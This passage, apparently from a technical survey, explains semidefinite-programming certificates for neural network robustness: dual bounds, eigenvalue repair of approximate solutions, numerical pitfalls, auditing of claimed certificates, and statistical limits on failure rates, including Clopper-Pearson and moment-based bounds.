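Set ε = 1 in the two-neuron network and write y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Put one multiplier a on the sum of the two ReLU equations, and b₁ and b₂ on the input ranges x₁² ≤ 1 and x₂² ≤ 1. The constraints z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y get the multiplier zero because the proof turns out not to need them. Then

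L = z₁ + z₂ + a(z₁y₁ − z₁² + z₂y₂ − z₂²) + b₁(1 − x₁²) + b₂(1 − x₂²).

The maximum follows in four steps:

1. The terms that contain z₁ are z₁(1 + ay₁) − az₁², a parabola whose peak is (1 + ay₁)²/(4a). The terms in z₂ have the same form. Since y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁ and y₁² + y₂² = 2x₁² + 2x₂², the two peaks add up to 1/(2a) + x₁ + (a/2)(x₁² + x₂²).
2. What remains in x₂ is (a/2 − b₂)x₂². If that coefficient were positive, L would grow without limit, so b₂ must be at least a/2. The cheapest choice is b₂ = a/2.
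3. What remains in x₁ is x₁ − dx₁², where d = b₁ − a/2. Its peak is 1/(4d).
4. Adding the constants b₁ + b₂ = a + d gives the bound a + 1/(2a) + d + 1/(4d).

The sum of the first two terms is smallest at a = 1/√2, where it equals √2. The sum of the last two is smallest at d = ½, where it equals 1. So the best bound is 1 + √2 ≈ 2.4142, with b₁ = (1 + √2)a/2 ≈ 0.8536 and b₂ = a/2 ≈ 0.3536. The vectors in the previous section give the same value as a lower bound, so this is the exact maximum of the activation program.

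Nobody needs these square roots to have a proof. With a = 0.70, b₁ = 0.85 and b₂ = 0.35, d is 0.5 and the bound is 0.7 + 0.7143 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.4143, or exactly 169/70. The complete certificate is one identity:

169/70 − (z₁ + z₂) =

0.7(z₁ − y₁/2 − 5/7)² + 0.7(z₂ − y₂/2 − 5/7)² + 0.5(1 − x₁)²

\+ 0.85(1 − x₁²) + 0.35(1 − x₂²)

\+ 0.7(z₁y₁ − z₁² + z₂y₂ − z₂²).

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms the identity. For example, at the input (1, 0), where both ReLUs output 1, each side equals 0.4143. The first line on the right is a sum of squares, the second is non-negative for every input in the square, and the third is zero for every actual ReLU output, so z₁ + z₂ cannot exceed 169/70. The hidden layer has no biases, so the bound scales with ε, and at ε = 0.4 it confirms the certificate from the previous section.

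Ordinary rounding to two decimals would have given a = 0.71 instead of 0.70. The coefficient a/2 − b₂ would then be +0.005, so L would have no maximum and the proof would fail. Overlooking this small term would give a bound of 2.4093, which is below the program's maximum. The proof can be repaired because 0.005x₂² is at most 0.005 inside the square, and adding that to 2.4093 gives 2.4143 again. This problem is common because the best multipliers lie on the edge of the admissible region, where a small error can push them outside it.

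### Repairing a bound with an eigenvalue

With thousands of unknowns, the same repair needs only one number, the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. It is simplest for the gradient program, which maximises ⟨M, P⟩ over positive semidefinite matrices P with diagonal entries of at most 1. Let D be the number of rows, which is one plus the number of inputs plus the number of hidden neurons. Choose any list c of D numbers and split the objective:

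⟨M, P⟩ = ⟨M − diag(c), P⟩ + Σ cᵢPᵢᵢ.

The first part is at most the largest eigenvalue of M − diag(c), or zero if none is positive, times the sum of P's diagonal entries, which is at most D. The second part is at most the sum of the positive entries of c. With λ⁺ for the largest eigenvalue or zero, this gives

⟨M, P⟩ ≤ D · λ⁺(M − diag(c)) + Σ max(cᵢ, 0).

Raghunathan and colleagues show that the minimum of the right-hand side equals the maximum of the gradient program. The formula puts no constraints on c, so every list c gives a valid bound.

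For the two-neuron network, D is 5 and the bound on the gradient is a quarter of the right-hand side. With c = 0, the largest eigenvalue is √6 and the bound is 3.06. The best c, in the order 1, t₁, t₂, r₁, r₂, is (2, 2 + √2, √2, √2, √2), which leaves no positive eigenvalue and gives a bound of 2.414. Rounded to one decimal, c becomes (2, 3.4, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4). A quarter of its sum, 9.6, is 2.4, which is too low because M − diag(c) now has a positive eigenvalue, √2 − 1.4 = 0.0142. Adding five times this eigenvalue, 0.071, to the sum gives the repaired bound, 9.671/4 = 2.418.

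The same repair also works for the activation program, which has more multipliers. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) rescales every activation so that its known range becomes −1 to 1. Every diagonal entry of P is then at most 1, and the paper adds this as a redundant constraint with multipliers κ. A point is now admissible if a certain matrix with κ on its diagonal is positive semidefinite. If the matrix's smallest eigenvalue is −δ, adding δ to every κ makes the point admissible and raises the bound by at most δ times half the number of rows. The paper uses this repair in a solver for large networks, which can then report a valid bound at any step.

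Because of that multiplication, even small eigenvalue errors can loosen the bound substantially. For the four-layer MNIST network, whose matrix has 1,135 rows, an eigenvalue of −0.001 loosens it by about 0.57. On the images that the 2018 certificate left undecided, the margin after the attack averaged only −1.2.

*Guaranteed Accuracy for Conic Programming Problems in Vector Lattices* (Jansson, 2007) treats the general case. After the solver finishes, a separate routine computes bounds from approximate solutions, which may violate both the primal and the dual constraints. If the approximations are poor, the bounds remain valid but become loose. The method needs an upper limit on the unknown matrix, since otherwise a negative eigenvalue could loosen the bound by any amount. Network verification always has such a limit, because the inputs lie in a bounded set and interval arithmetic bounds every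 activation.

### Training against the bound

The eigenvalue formula also makes the bound differentiable. Suppose no other eigenvalue equals the largest one, and let u be its unit eigenvector. A small change in the entry Mᵢⱼ then changes the largest eigenvalue by uᵢuⱼ times that change. The entries of M are products of the network's weights, so the chain rule gives the effect of each weight on the bound. Gradient descent can then lower the bound during training by adjusting the weights and c together.

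Raghunathan and colleagues added the bound for each of the 45 pairs of classes to the usual classification loss. Solving the programs at every training step would have been too slow, since an off-the-shelf solver took about ten minutes for one pair and around eight hours for a whole network. With the dual, each step requires computing only top eigenvectors. They reduced the computation further by picking one class at random at each step and updating only its nine pairs. They also gave more weight to the pairs that most often determined the worst margin, which improved both the certificate and the resistance to PGD. After training, the bounds from the trained c were nearly as low as those from solving the programs fully.

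They argue that when a bound is inaccurate, it is better to minimise an upper bound than a lower one. Adversarial training, the usual alternative, minimises the loss under a particular attack, which is a lower bound on the worst loss. Weights that make the attack weak then look good even if the network is no safer. A loose upper bound makes weights look worse than they are, so the optimiser tends to avoid them.

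The experiments partly support this. No attack can fool the network trained on the bound on more than 35% of the images, as mentioned earlier, and PGD exceeded that rate on two networks trained with penalties on the size of their weight matrices. But PGD fooled the network trained on the bound on 15–16% of the images, compared with 11% for an adversarially trained network of the same design.

### Tolerances, eigenvalue estimates and exact arithmetic

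Solvers are designed to accept small constraint violations. In *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) point out that the commercial solver MOSEK has settings that allow violated constraints and may permit negative eigenvalues. In one case they found equality constraints violated by on the order of 10⁻⁵. They couldn't diagnose the problem because MOSEK is closed-source, so they used an open-source solver instead.

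Such residuals usually do little harm, but they can be serious for some programs. Jansson discusses ill-posed problems, for which an arbitrarily small change in the data can change the optimal value by any amount while barely affecting the solver's stopping test. He cites a count of 32 ill-posed problems among the 85 in SDPLIB, a standard test collection.

Estimating the largest eigenvalue of A is riskier, because the error always makes the bound too low. The usual fast method, the Lanczos algorithm, returns the largest value of uᵀAu it can find among vectors u of length 1 in a small subspace. No vector of length 1 gives a value above the largest eigenvalue, so the algorithm tends to underestimate it.

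Dathathri and colleagues found that, for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the bound computed with Lanczos was on average 0.14 lower than the one computed with a full eigendecomposition. With an error of that size, an image whose proper bound is +0.1 would get −0.04 and pass as certified. They use Lanczos while optimising and a full decomposition for every bound they report. The full decomposition takes about five minutes on this network, compared with a fraction of a second for Lanczos, and two hours on another of their networks. Where even one decomposition takes too much computation, they suggest using high-confidence error limits for Lanczos, but the certificate then holds only with high probability.

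A full decomposition also runs in floating-point arithmetic, though its error is normally far smaller than 0.14. Mathematicians who use SDPs in proofs go further and establish exact solutions. *Three-point bounds for sphere packing* (2022) starts from a high-precision numerical solution and then proves that an exact one exists. In physics, *A Hierarchy of Exact Lower Bounds on the Laughlin Spectral Gap* (2026) turns a solver's output into an exact point with rational coordinates. One such certificate is public, along with a program that verifies it. The identity with 169/70 is a small certificate of the same kind.

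Network verification requires only part of this work. In the sphere-packing problem, the matrix must satisfy a list of equations exactly. In the dual bound, one computes S directly from the multipliers, so the corresponding equations hold automatically, and one needs to check only the signs of the multipliers and the smallest eigenvalue.

### Interior-point vanishing in deep networks

Interior-point solvers rely on strict feasibility, which means that some admissible P has only positive eigenvalues. Without it, there may be no best multiplier. For example, the maximum of z subject to z² ≤ 0 is 0. With a multiplier b on the constraint, the Lagrangian is z − bz², and its maximum, 1/(4b), is the bound. This is 0.025 for b = 10 and 0.00025 for b = 1,000, but no multiplier gives 0, so the solver keeps increasing b without reaching an optimum. Tolerances also cause larger errors, since a solver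 that accepts z² ≤ 10⁻⁶ lets z rise to 10⁻³.

A neuron that is off throughout the perturbation set creates this situation, because its upper limit of 0 forces the diagonal entry P[z²] to be 0. Preprocessing can delete neurons known to be always off, but identifying all of them is about as hard as the original verification problem. A neuron with very small weights has a milder effect of the same kind, because its diagonal entry must be small and the smallest eigenvalue of P cannot exceed any of P's diagonal entries.

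Ueda and colleagues tested how the problem depends on depth. They trained networks with 2 to 16 layers of 20 neurons on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. For each depth, they paired five networks with ten images shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels. In each of these 50 cases, they maximized the smallest eigenvalue of P over all admissible P. A positive maximum means that the program is strictly feasible. They ran the solver in 512-bit arithmetic to avoid rounding errors.

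On MNIST the average result fell from 2 × 10⁻⁵ at two layers to 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ at eight. The solver finished 98% of the cases at each depth up to eight layers, then 18% at ten, 2% at twelve and none at sixteen. The pattern on Fashion-MNIST was almost the same.

With ten or more layers, the reported averages are slightly negative. The negative values must be numerical error, because every real input gives an admissible P with no negative eigenvalue. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a missing interior from an extremely thin one, though both make the problem hard to solve numerically. A further check on four networks from earlier research is much weaker evidence, because it used one case per network and ordinary precision. Its results ranged from −1.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, so the error was at least as large as the quantity being measured.

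The paper then compares five remedies on full-size MNIST images, again with 50 cases per depth. A case counts as solved if the primal and dual values agree to within 10⁻⁶. These are the numbers of failures for two existing programs and the two remedies that helped:

| Layers | Activation program of 2018 | Later version with LP constraints | ReLU equation loosened by 0.01 | Hidden-layer bounds removed |
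|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 and 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 43 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 50 | 50 | 11 | 0 |
| 16 | 50 | 50 | 38 | 17 |

Over all depths the activation program failed on 144 of 350 cases, and removing the limits on hidden activations rescued 127 of them. The other three remedies hardly helped. One replaced the ReLU with a region that also contains a leaky ReLU, which has a slight slope for negative inputs. The other two rescaled the matrix and the network's weights. (The weight rescaling, as printed, divides each layer's weights and biases by the same constant. That preserves the network's output only if the biases are zero, since a later bias also needs the factors of all earlier layers.)

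Both remedies in the table keep the failure-rate bounds sound but can make them looser. Loosening the ReLU equation raised them considerably. Removing the hidden-layer bounds raised them only slightly, and Ueda and colleagues conclude that the hidden-layer bounds are useless and even harmful.

That conclusion goes too far. It conflicts with the 2018 finding by Raghunathan and colleagues that their program certified very few images without these bounds. The newer comparison uses much narrower networks and averages only over cases that every method solved, which excludes most cases with deep networks. It also compares optimal values rather than numbers of certified images. It is sensible to run the program with and without these bounds and keep the lower result, since both results are valid upper bounds.

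Mathematicians usually fix a missing interior with facial reduction, which rewrites the program in a smaller space where an interior exists. The simplest case is deleting a neuron that is always off. Ueda and colleagues did not try the general method because it requires solving more SDPs and may cause numerical problems of its own.

Weak duality holds even under interior-point vanishing, so admissible multipliers from a failed run still give a valid bound. The table counts runs that failed the stopping test, and some of them may have produced multipliers that would certify the image after a repair. However, the value a solver prints when it has trouble converging may not be a valid bound.

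### Auditing a claimed certificate

To check the bound, an auditor needs the network's weights, the image and its label, the perturbation set, the limits on the hidden activations and the multipliers for each wrong class, but not the solver.

1. Rebuild the matrix from the weights and compare it with the network on random inputs. The misprinted matrix of the gradient program shows why: for a single neuron max(0, x₁ − x₂) and a clean input of (0, 0), it gives an upper bound of ε, but the true maximum is 2ε.
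2. Recompute the limits on the hidden activations with a sound method, and confirm that they apply to the values after the ReLU. If any limit is too narrow, the program excludes real cases and the bound proves nothing.
3. Check the sign of every inequality multiplier. Replace any negative one with zero before going on, since the bound is invalid otherwise.
4. Compute the smallest eigenvalue with a full decomposition, allow for its rounding error, and add the cost of the repair. Don't accept a Lanczos estimate without a proven limit on its error.
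5. Calculate the bound from the repaired multipliers. Ignore the solver's primal value and its report of success.
6. Require a negative bound for every wrong class, with some room to spare. The proof concerns exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its results, so a bound of −10⁻⁷ is not enough.
7. Run PGD on the certified images. A single success within the perturbation set proves that the certificate or the code behind it contains an error.
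8. Find out what happened to images on which the solver failed or ran out of time. They count as uncertified, and leaving them out would make the upper bound on the failure rate too low.

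## From certified inputs to a failure rate

Each certificate covers only one image, so we bound the failure rate over a set of images from above by counting every image without a certificate as a failure.

### The counting rule

1. Fix the network, the perturbation set and a time limit per image, then draw n labelled images.
2. Run the network on each image. If it picks the wrong class, count the image as failed.
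3. Run PGD on the rest. If it finds a misclassified point, count the image as failed. This step only saves work, since no sound method could certify such an image.
4. For each remaining image, compute a valid upper bound on the margin of every wrong class.
5. Clear the image if all of these bounds are negative. Otherwise count it as failed, whether a bound came out too high, the solver broke down or the time ran out.
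6. Divide the number of failed images by n.

An image is certified only if the bound for every wrong class is negative. If a handwritten 3 has negative bounds for eight wrong classes and +0.1 for "8", an attack might still make the classifier label it an 8. The nine bounds can come from different methods, so a linear program can rule out some classes and a semidefinite program the others.

Step 2 is redundant only if the margins use the true label. Negative bounds then imply that the network classifies the clean image correctly, because that image belongs to the perturbation set. Some verification code instead checks that the network's prediction stays the same, and an image to which the network always gives the same wrong label would pass that check.

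The proof that the share is an upper bound is short. For image i, let Aᵢ = 1 if the attack succeeds, Fᵢ = 1 if the network misclassifies any point in the perturbation set, and Uᵢ = 1 if the image remains uncleared. Each is 0 otherwise. If Uᵢ = 0, every wrong class has a negative margin everywhere in the set, so Fᵢ = 0. If Aᵢ = 1, the attack has found a misclassified point, so Fᵢ = 1. Therefore Aᵢ ≤ Fᵢ ≤ Uᵢ for every image, and averaging over the sample gives

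(1/n) ΣAᵢ ≤ (1/n) ΣFᵢ ≤ (1/n) ΣUᵢ.

The middle term is the sample's robust error. The proof doesn't depend on how the network was trained or how well the solver worked. A short time limit can make the upper bound higher than necessary, but the bound remains valid.

### The 2018 results on MNIST

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the activation program on three networks with ε = 0.1, using the same 1,000 random MNIST test images for every network and method. Two of the networks are the ones with 500 hidden neurons described earlier. They are called gradient-trained and LP-trained here, after the bounds that their training kept small. The third, called PGD-trained, is the four-layer network. Its training mixed ordinary images with images attacked by PGD at ε = 0.3, three times the size used in the test.

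None of the three training procedures involved the activation program. These are the shares of images that each attack broke or each certificate failed to clear:

| Method | Gradient-trained | LP-trained | PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attack (lower bound) | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Activation program | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Linear program | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Gradient program | 35% | 93% | not applicable |

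The linear program and the gradient program each gave useful bounds only on the network trained for it. The activation program gave useful bounds on all three networks, and it gave tighter bounds than the other two methods did on their own networks. For the gradient-trained network, it lowered the upper bound on the failure rate from 35% to 20% without any change to the weights. At least 150 of the 1,000 images were therefore safe even though the gradient program could not certify them.

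An exact method can also leave images undecided if it doesn't finish. Raghunathan and colleagues report that a concurrent exact search by Tjeng and Tedrake gave a certified error of 30% on the gradient-trained network. A completed search would have decided every image, so the excess over 20% presumably comes from searches that hit a limit.

### What the interval from 9% to 18% means

Both limits for the PGD-trained network are proven for these 1,000 images, so the range between them isn't a confidence interval, and its midpoint of 13.5% isn't an estimate of the failure rate.

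The intervals are sometimes enough to rank two networks. The PGD-trained network fails on at most 18% of the images and the LP-trained network on at least 18%, so, up to rounding, the PGD-trained network is at least as robust on this sample. Its interval of 9–18% overlaps the gradient-trained network's interval of 15–20%, so the intervals are not enough to rank those two.

The attack margins averaged −1.2 on the open cases and −4.5 on the certified images, but they could not show whether the attack was too weak or the certificate too loose.

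Later work largely settled the question in favour of the loose certificate. Dathathri and colleagues ran the same three networks through their own solver on 500 test images, and they replaced the interval-arithmetic limits on the hidden neurons with tighter ones. The table compares the lower bound from PGD and the upper bound from the SDP in the two experiments:

| Experiment | Gradient-trained | LP-trained | PGD-trained |
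|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, 1,000 images | 15–20% | 18–20% | 9–18% |
| 2020, 500 images | 13.6–14.8% | 18.8–19.8% | 6.6–9.0% |

For the PGD-trained network, the open cases fell from 9% of the sample to 2.4%. Most of the images that the 2018 certificate left open were therefore probably safe. The 2018 paper suggested that stronger attacks might break many of them, but that looks wrong. The newer intervals don't overlap, so all three networks can be ranked on those 500 images.

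The two upper bounds, 18% and 9%, are harder to compare because the samples differ. Raghunathan and colleagues reported an ordinary test error of 4.2% for the gradient-trained network, but it misclassified only 2.4% of the 500 images. A random sample of 500 would produce so few errors only about 2% of the time, so these images may have been easier than average. The results table in the 2020 paper lists the 2018 figures next to results for the new sample. The width of each interval is more informative, since both ends come from the same images.

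### From the sample to the population

These figures describe only the images in the sample. To generalize to all handwritten digits, let θ be the robust error of the population, and suppose the images are independent draws from that population. The number of truly vulnerable images in the sample then follows a binomial distribution, and standard confidence limits apply.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest limit. With k vulnerable images among n, the following holds with 95% confidence:

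θ ≤ k/n + √(ln 20 / 2n).

Nobody knows k, but it is at most the number of uncleared images, and using a larger number in the formula only raises the limit. If the 18% is 180 uncleared images out of 1,000, the second term is 0.0387 and the limit is 21.9%.

The Clopper-Pearson limit is tighter because it uses the binomial distribution itself. It is the value of θ at which a sample with 180 or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly 5%. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) states it as a quantile of the Beta distribution, which most statistical software can compute. For S failures among N images and an error probability ζ, the limit is

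Q(1 − ζ; S + 1, N − S).

Here that is the 95% quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters 181 and 820, or 20.1%. The table gives both limits for several samples:

| Images | Uncleared | Hoeffding | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 36 (18%) | 26.7% | 23.1% |
| 1,000 | 180 (18%) | 21.9% | 20.1% |
| 10,000 | 1,800 (18%) | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 3.9% | 0.30% |

If the certificate keeps failing on the same share of images, a larger sample brings the limit closer to 18% but not below it. For the four-layer network in 2018, sampling added about two percentage points to the bound, while the gap between attack and certificate was nine points. A better relaxation could therefore have lowered the bound more than a larger sample. Sampling adds more when the sample is small. Chiu and colleagues left 36.5% of 200 images unverified on their largest network, and the Clopper-Pearson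 limit for that result is about 42.5%, six points higher.

The same method gives a lower limit from the attack results. If PGD breaks 90 of 1,000 images, the population's robust error θ is at least about 7.5% with 95% confidence. The upper and lower limits each fail at most 5% of the time, so θ lies between about 7.5% and 20.1% with at least 90% confidence.

When the number of uncleared images replaces k, the upper limit stays valid even if someone tunes the verifier on the test images, for example by trying five relaxations and keeping the best result for each image. A sound verifier never clears a vulnerable image, so the count can't fall below the number of vulnerable images, which was fixed when the images were drawn. Tuning the network on those images can invalidate the limit, because it changes which images are vulnerable.

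### Conditions on the confidence limit

*CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control policies, explains that the Clopper-Pearson guarantee holds at every sample size but requires independent and identically distributed trials. *CORE-RL* resets its simulator to a random state before each trial so that nothing carries over. Image collections often violate the independence requirement. A thousand frames from ten car journeys give much less information about the failure rate than a thousand frames from a thousand different journeys, because a classifier tends to fail on neighbouring frames together.

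The limit is also slightly conservative, because counts are whole numbers and the coverage can't be exactly 95% at every rate. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a version that uses an extra random number to make the coverage exact. For 180 failures in 1,000, the randomized version would lower the limit by at most 0.1 percentage points. When there are no failures, it would give a limit of zero one time in twenty, which makes it unsuitable for a safety report.

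A semidefinite certificate with a valid dual bound has no probability of being wrong, so the only randomness is in the choice of images. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer, and each of its certificates has a small probability of being wrong. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) therefore uses an extra calculation to turn the number of certificates into a lower bound on the certified accuracy of the test set.

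### Very low failure rates

If the verifier certifies all n images, the 95% Clopper-Pearson upper limit θ on the failure rate solves (1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05. For large n, θ is close to ln 20 / n, or about 3/n. *CC-Cert* (2021) uses a limit of the same form, C/n, for random transformations of an image when none of them misleads the classifier. At 95% confidence, C is about 3.

Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore requires clearing about three million images without exception. If one image is not cleared, the constant rises from 3.0 to 4.7 and the requirement rises to 4.7 million images. Hoeffding's inequality is impractical at this scale because it would require about 1.5 trillion images. At the 25 minutes per image that the 2018 programs took, three million images would take one machine more than 140 years.

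Certification needs as many images as ordinary testing to establish the same upper bound on the failure rate, but it checks each image's whole perturbation set instead of a single point.

Proving a very low failure rate requires a classifier that is almost never wrong and a relaxation that is almost never loose, and meeting these requirements is a bigger obstacle than computing time. If the certificate fails on even one safe image in a thousand, the uncleared share stays near 0.1%, and testing more images can't bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to one in a million. Ordinary mistakes also keep the bound high. The PGD-trained network misclassified 1.6% of the clean images in the 2020 sample, so its robust error is far above one in a million whatever the certificate can prove.

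### How a reported rate can mislead

The most common problem is the choice of denominator. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018) defines the adversarial error rate as the number of test examples that have an adversarial example, divided by the size of the whole test set. Dividing by the number of correctly classified images instead makes a network look better. One of the networks that Dathathri and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, classified 74.2% of the images correctly, and their method verified 39.6% of all the images. The upper bound on robust error is therefore 60.4%. Counting only the correctly classified images would raise the verified share to 53% and make the bound appear to be 47%.

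An average of bounds is not a failure rate either, because it can be well below zero while several of the images in it have positive bounds. Chiu and colleagues compute verified accuracy over all 200 images, and they also plot average margins for the first ten correctly classified images. Those averages are a reasonable way to compare verifiers.

The first images in a file are a random sample only if the file is in random order. Training images are worse, because training has already pushed their margins down. Their certificates are still correct, but the share of training images left uncleared is a poor estimate of the share for new images.

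Choosing a network on the test images causes a milder version of this problem. If a developer trains 20 networks and reports the one with the fewest uncleared images, part of its advantage is luck. The developer can either test the chosen network on a fresh sample or apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error probability by the number of candidates. Lowering that probability from 0.05 to 0.05/20 = 0.0025 raises the Clopper-Pearson limit for 180 uncleared images in 1,000 from 20.1% to 21.6%. Trying several values of ε and reporting the most favorable one requires the same correction. Raghunathan and colleagues avoided the problem for the PGD-trained network by tuning its training settings on a separate holdout set.

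The confidence limit also applies only to the distribution that the sample came from. A limit computed from clean scans of digits may not hold for digits photographed in poor light. If the probability of every event differs by at most δ between the two distributions, the failure rate can rise by at most δ. A shift of one percentage point would raise a limit of 20% only to 21%, but it would raise a limit of one in a million to just over 1%. For images, δ is very hard to measure.

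Finally, the perturbation set may leave out changes that cause failures. Moving a digit sideways by one pixel can turn pixels at the edge of a stroke from black to white, ten times the change that ε = 0.1 allows. A network could have a certified robust error of zero at that ε and still fail whenever someone shifts the image slightly. The activation program can handle other perturbation sets if someone first describes them with linear and quadratic constraints.

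## Bounding failure probability over a whole input distribution or region

A bound from counting test images is only as precise as the sample allows. Another approach needs no test images and bounds the probability of failure directly from a description of the input distribution, sometimes only its mean and covariance.

### The moment method

Let F be the set of inputs on which the classifier fails. Suppose that a quadratic function q is non-negative everywhere and at least 1 on F. Then q is never below the function that equals 1 on F and 0 elsewhere, and averaging both over a random input X gives

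P(X in F) ≤ E[q(X)].

If q(x) = xᵀHx + 2gᵀx + r, then the expectation of q(X) is ⟨H, S⟩ + 2gᵀμ + r, where μ is the mean of X and S is its covariance matrix plus μμᵀ. So the bound depends on the distribution of X only through its mean and covariance.

In one dimension the best quadratic is easy to find. Take a margin m with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1. (With the opposite sign convention, this is a safety margin whose mean lies three standard deviations above zero.) The classifier fails when m ≥ 0. A suitable quadratic is

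q(m) = ((m + c)/c)², with c > 0,

because it is never negative, equals 1 at m = 0 and rises from there. Its expectation is (1 + (c − 3)²)/c². With c = 3 this gives 1/9, or 11.1%. The best choice is c = 10/3, which gives exactly 10%. If the margin had a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the classifier would fail only 0.13% of the time.

The bound of 10% is nevertheless the best possible from this information. If the margin is 0 with probability 0.1 and −10/3 with probability 0.9, its mean is −3, its variance is 0.9 × 100/9 − 9 = 1, and the classifier fails 10% of the time. Comanor, Vandenberghe and Boyd work through the same case in different units in *Semidefinite Programming and Multivariate Chebyshev Bounds*. Their variable has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and must stay between −1 and 1. The upper limit is three standard deviations above the mean, and the bound is again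 10%.

With more dimensions, finding the best quadratic becomes a semidefinite program. Suppose that an input is safe when s₁(x), …, sₖ(x) are all negative, where each sᵢ is linear or quadratic. The classifier fails if any of them is zero or more. To make q at least 1 there, look for multipliers τᵢ ≥ 0 such that

q(x) − 1 − τᵢsᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every x and every i.

This implies q(x) ≥ 1 wherever sᵢ(x) ≥ 0. As in the dual bound, each condition holds exactly when the matrix of the quadratic is positive semidefinite. These matrices are linear in the unknowns H, g, r and τᵢ, and so is the expectation that the program minimises.

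In *Generalized Chebyshev Bounds via Semidefinite Programming*, Vandenberghe, Boyd and Comanor (2007) prove that the optimum is the best bound that the mean and covariance allow. The proof uses the solution of the dual program to construct a worst-case distribution with finitely many possible values. In one two-dimensional example, the input is safe with probability at least 0.3992. A distribution on six points, five of them on the edge of the safe set, attains this bound.

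For a linear classifier, each sᵢ is the margin of one wrong class, and a single program handles all the classes together. This can give a much tighter bound than adding up a separate bound for each class. If the boundaries with two wrong classes lie three standard deviations from the mean on opposite sides, the separate bounds are 10% each, or 20% in total. The quadratic x²/9, with x measured in standard deviations from the mean, covers both sides and gives a bound of 11.1%.

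Comanor and colleagues apply the method to a simple classifier of this kind, a radio receiver that must tell which of seven signals someone sent over a noisy channel. The receiver picks the nearest signal, scaling distances by each signal's noise. Six quadratic inequalities describe the region where it identifies a given signal correctly. The bound on its error holds for any noise with the stated covariance.

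This generality makes the bound loose. Vandenberghe and colleagues warn that the worst-case distribution is often unrealistic, and *Generalized Gauss Inequalities via Semidefinite Programming* attributes the looseness to the fact that this distribution is discrete. Sensor noise does not concentrate on a few points that lie on the decision boundary. Ruling out such cases tightens the bound somewhat. For a distribution with a single peak, a known inequality multiplies the one-sided bound by 4/9, which lowers 10% to 4.4%. Further assumptions, such as ones about higher moments, can lower it more, although the resulting bounds are generally no longer the best possible.

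Bounds that use only the mean and variance cannot prove very low failure rates in practice. Proving a rate of one in a million requires the mean margin to lie 1,000 standard deviations below zero, whereas 4.75 would be enough if the margin were Gaussian. The bound also holds only if the mean and covariance are correct. A sensor's specification may state them, but for photographs they have to be estimated from a sample, and the bound is then no longer certain.

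### Carrying a distribution through a network

A ReLU network's failure set has no short description in terms of quadratic functions of the input. In *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) therefore choose a region that contains the random input with probability at least p, then prove that the network is safe everywhere in that region. The probability of failure is then at most 1 − p.

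The region is an ellipsoid around the mean μ:

(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) ≤ k²,

where Σ is the covariance matrix and k is the radius in standard deviations. For Gaussian inputs, k² comes from the chi-squared distribution. For any other distribution with n inputs and the same mean and covariance, k² = n/(1 − p) is enough. This follows from the moment method, because the left-hand side has expectation n, and dividing it by k² gives a suitable quadratic.

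The second step uses the same description of the ReLU as the activation program, with one addition. For any two neurons i and j in a layer, with inputs y and outputs z,

(zⱼ − zᵢ)² ≤ (zⱼ − zᵢ)(yⱼ − yᵢ).

This holds because the ReLU never decreases and its slope is at most 1. Fazlyab and colleagues add up the ellipsoid's inequality and all the ReLU constraints, each scaled by an adjustable multiplier. If a matrix built from this sum has no positive eigenvalue, the network maps every point of the first ellipsoid into a second one. Finding the smallest such second ellipsoid is a convex problem, and that ellipsoid contains the random output with probability at least p.

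To bound the probability of a violation, one looks for the largest p at which the input ellipsoid is still provably safe. The paper formulates this problem and describes it as a straightforward extension, but gives no numerical example. As an example, suppose the inputs to the two-neuron network from the earlier sections are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. On a disc of radius ρ, the activation program gives an exact bound of 2ρ on z₁ + z₂, so the network is safe inside the disc of radius 0.5. A Gaussian input falls outside that disc with probability exp(−0.5²/(2 × 0.2²)), or 4.4%, which bounds the probability of a violation. For other distributions with the same mean and standard deviation, the bound is 2 × 0.04/0.25, or 32%.

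The moment method can also do this in one step. The derivation of the dual bound showed that, for any a > 0,

z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1/(2a) + x₁ + (a/2)(x₁² + x₂²).

The left-hand side is never negative and is at least 1 whenever the network fails, so the right-hand side is a suitable quadratic. Its expectation is 1/(2a) + 0.04a, which is 28.3% at a = 3.5.

| Method | Assumption about the inputs | Bound on failure probability |
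|---|---|---|
| True value | Gaussian | 0.64% |
| Safe ellipsoid | Gaussian | 4.4% |
| Single quadratic | Mean and covariance only | 28.3% |
| Safe ellipsoid | Mean and covariance only | 32% |

With many inputs the ellipsoid becomes very wasteful. A linear classifier shows this clearly because it needs no relaxation. The next table gives the distance between the mean margin and zero, in standard deviations of the margin, that each method needs to prove a failure probability of at most 5%:

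| Method | 2 inputs | 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| True requirement for Gaussian inputs | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Moment method applied to the margin | 4.36 | 4.36 |
| Gaussian ellipsoid | 2.45 | 29.2 |
| Ellipsoid from mean and covariance only | 6.32 | 125 |

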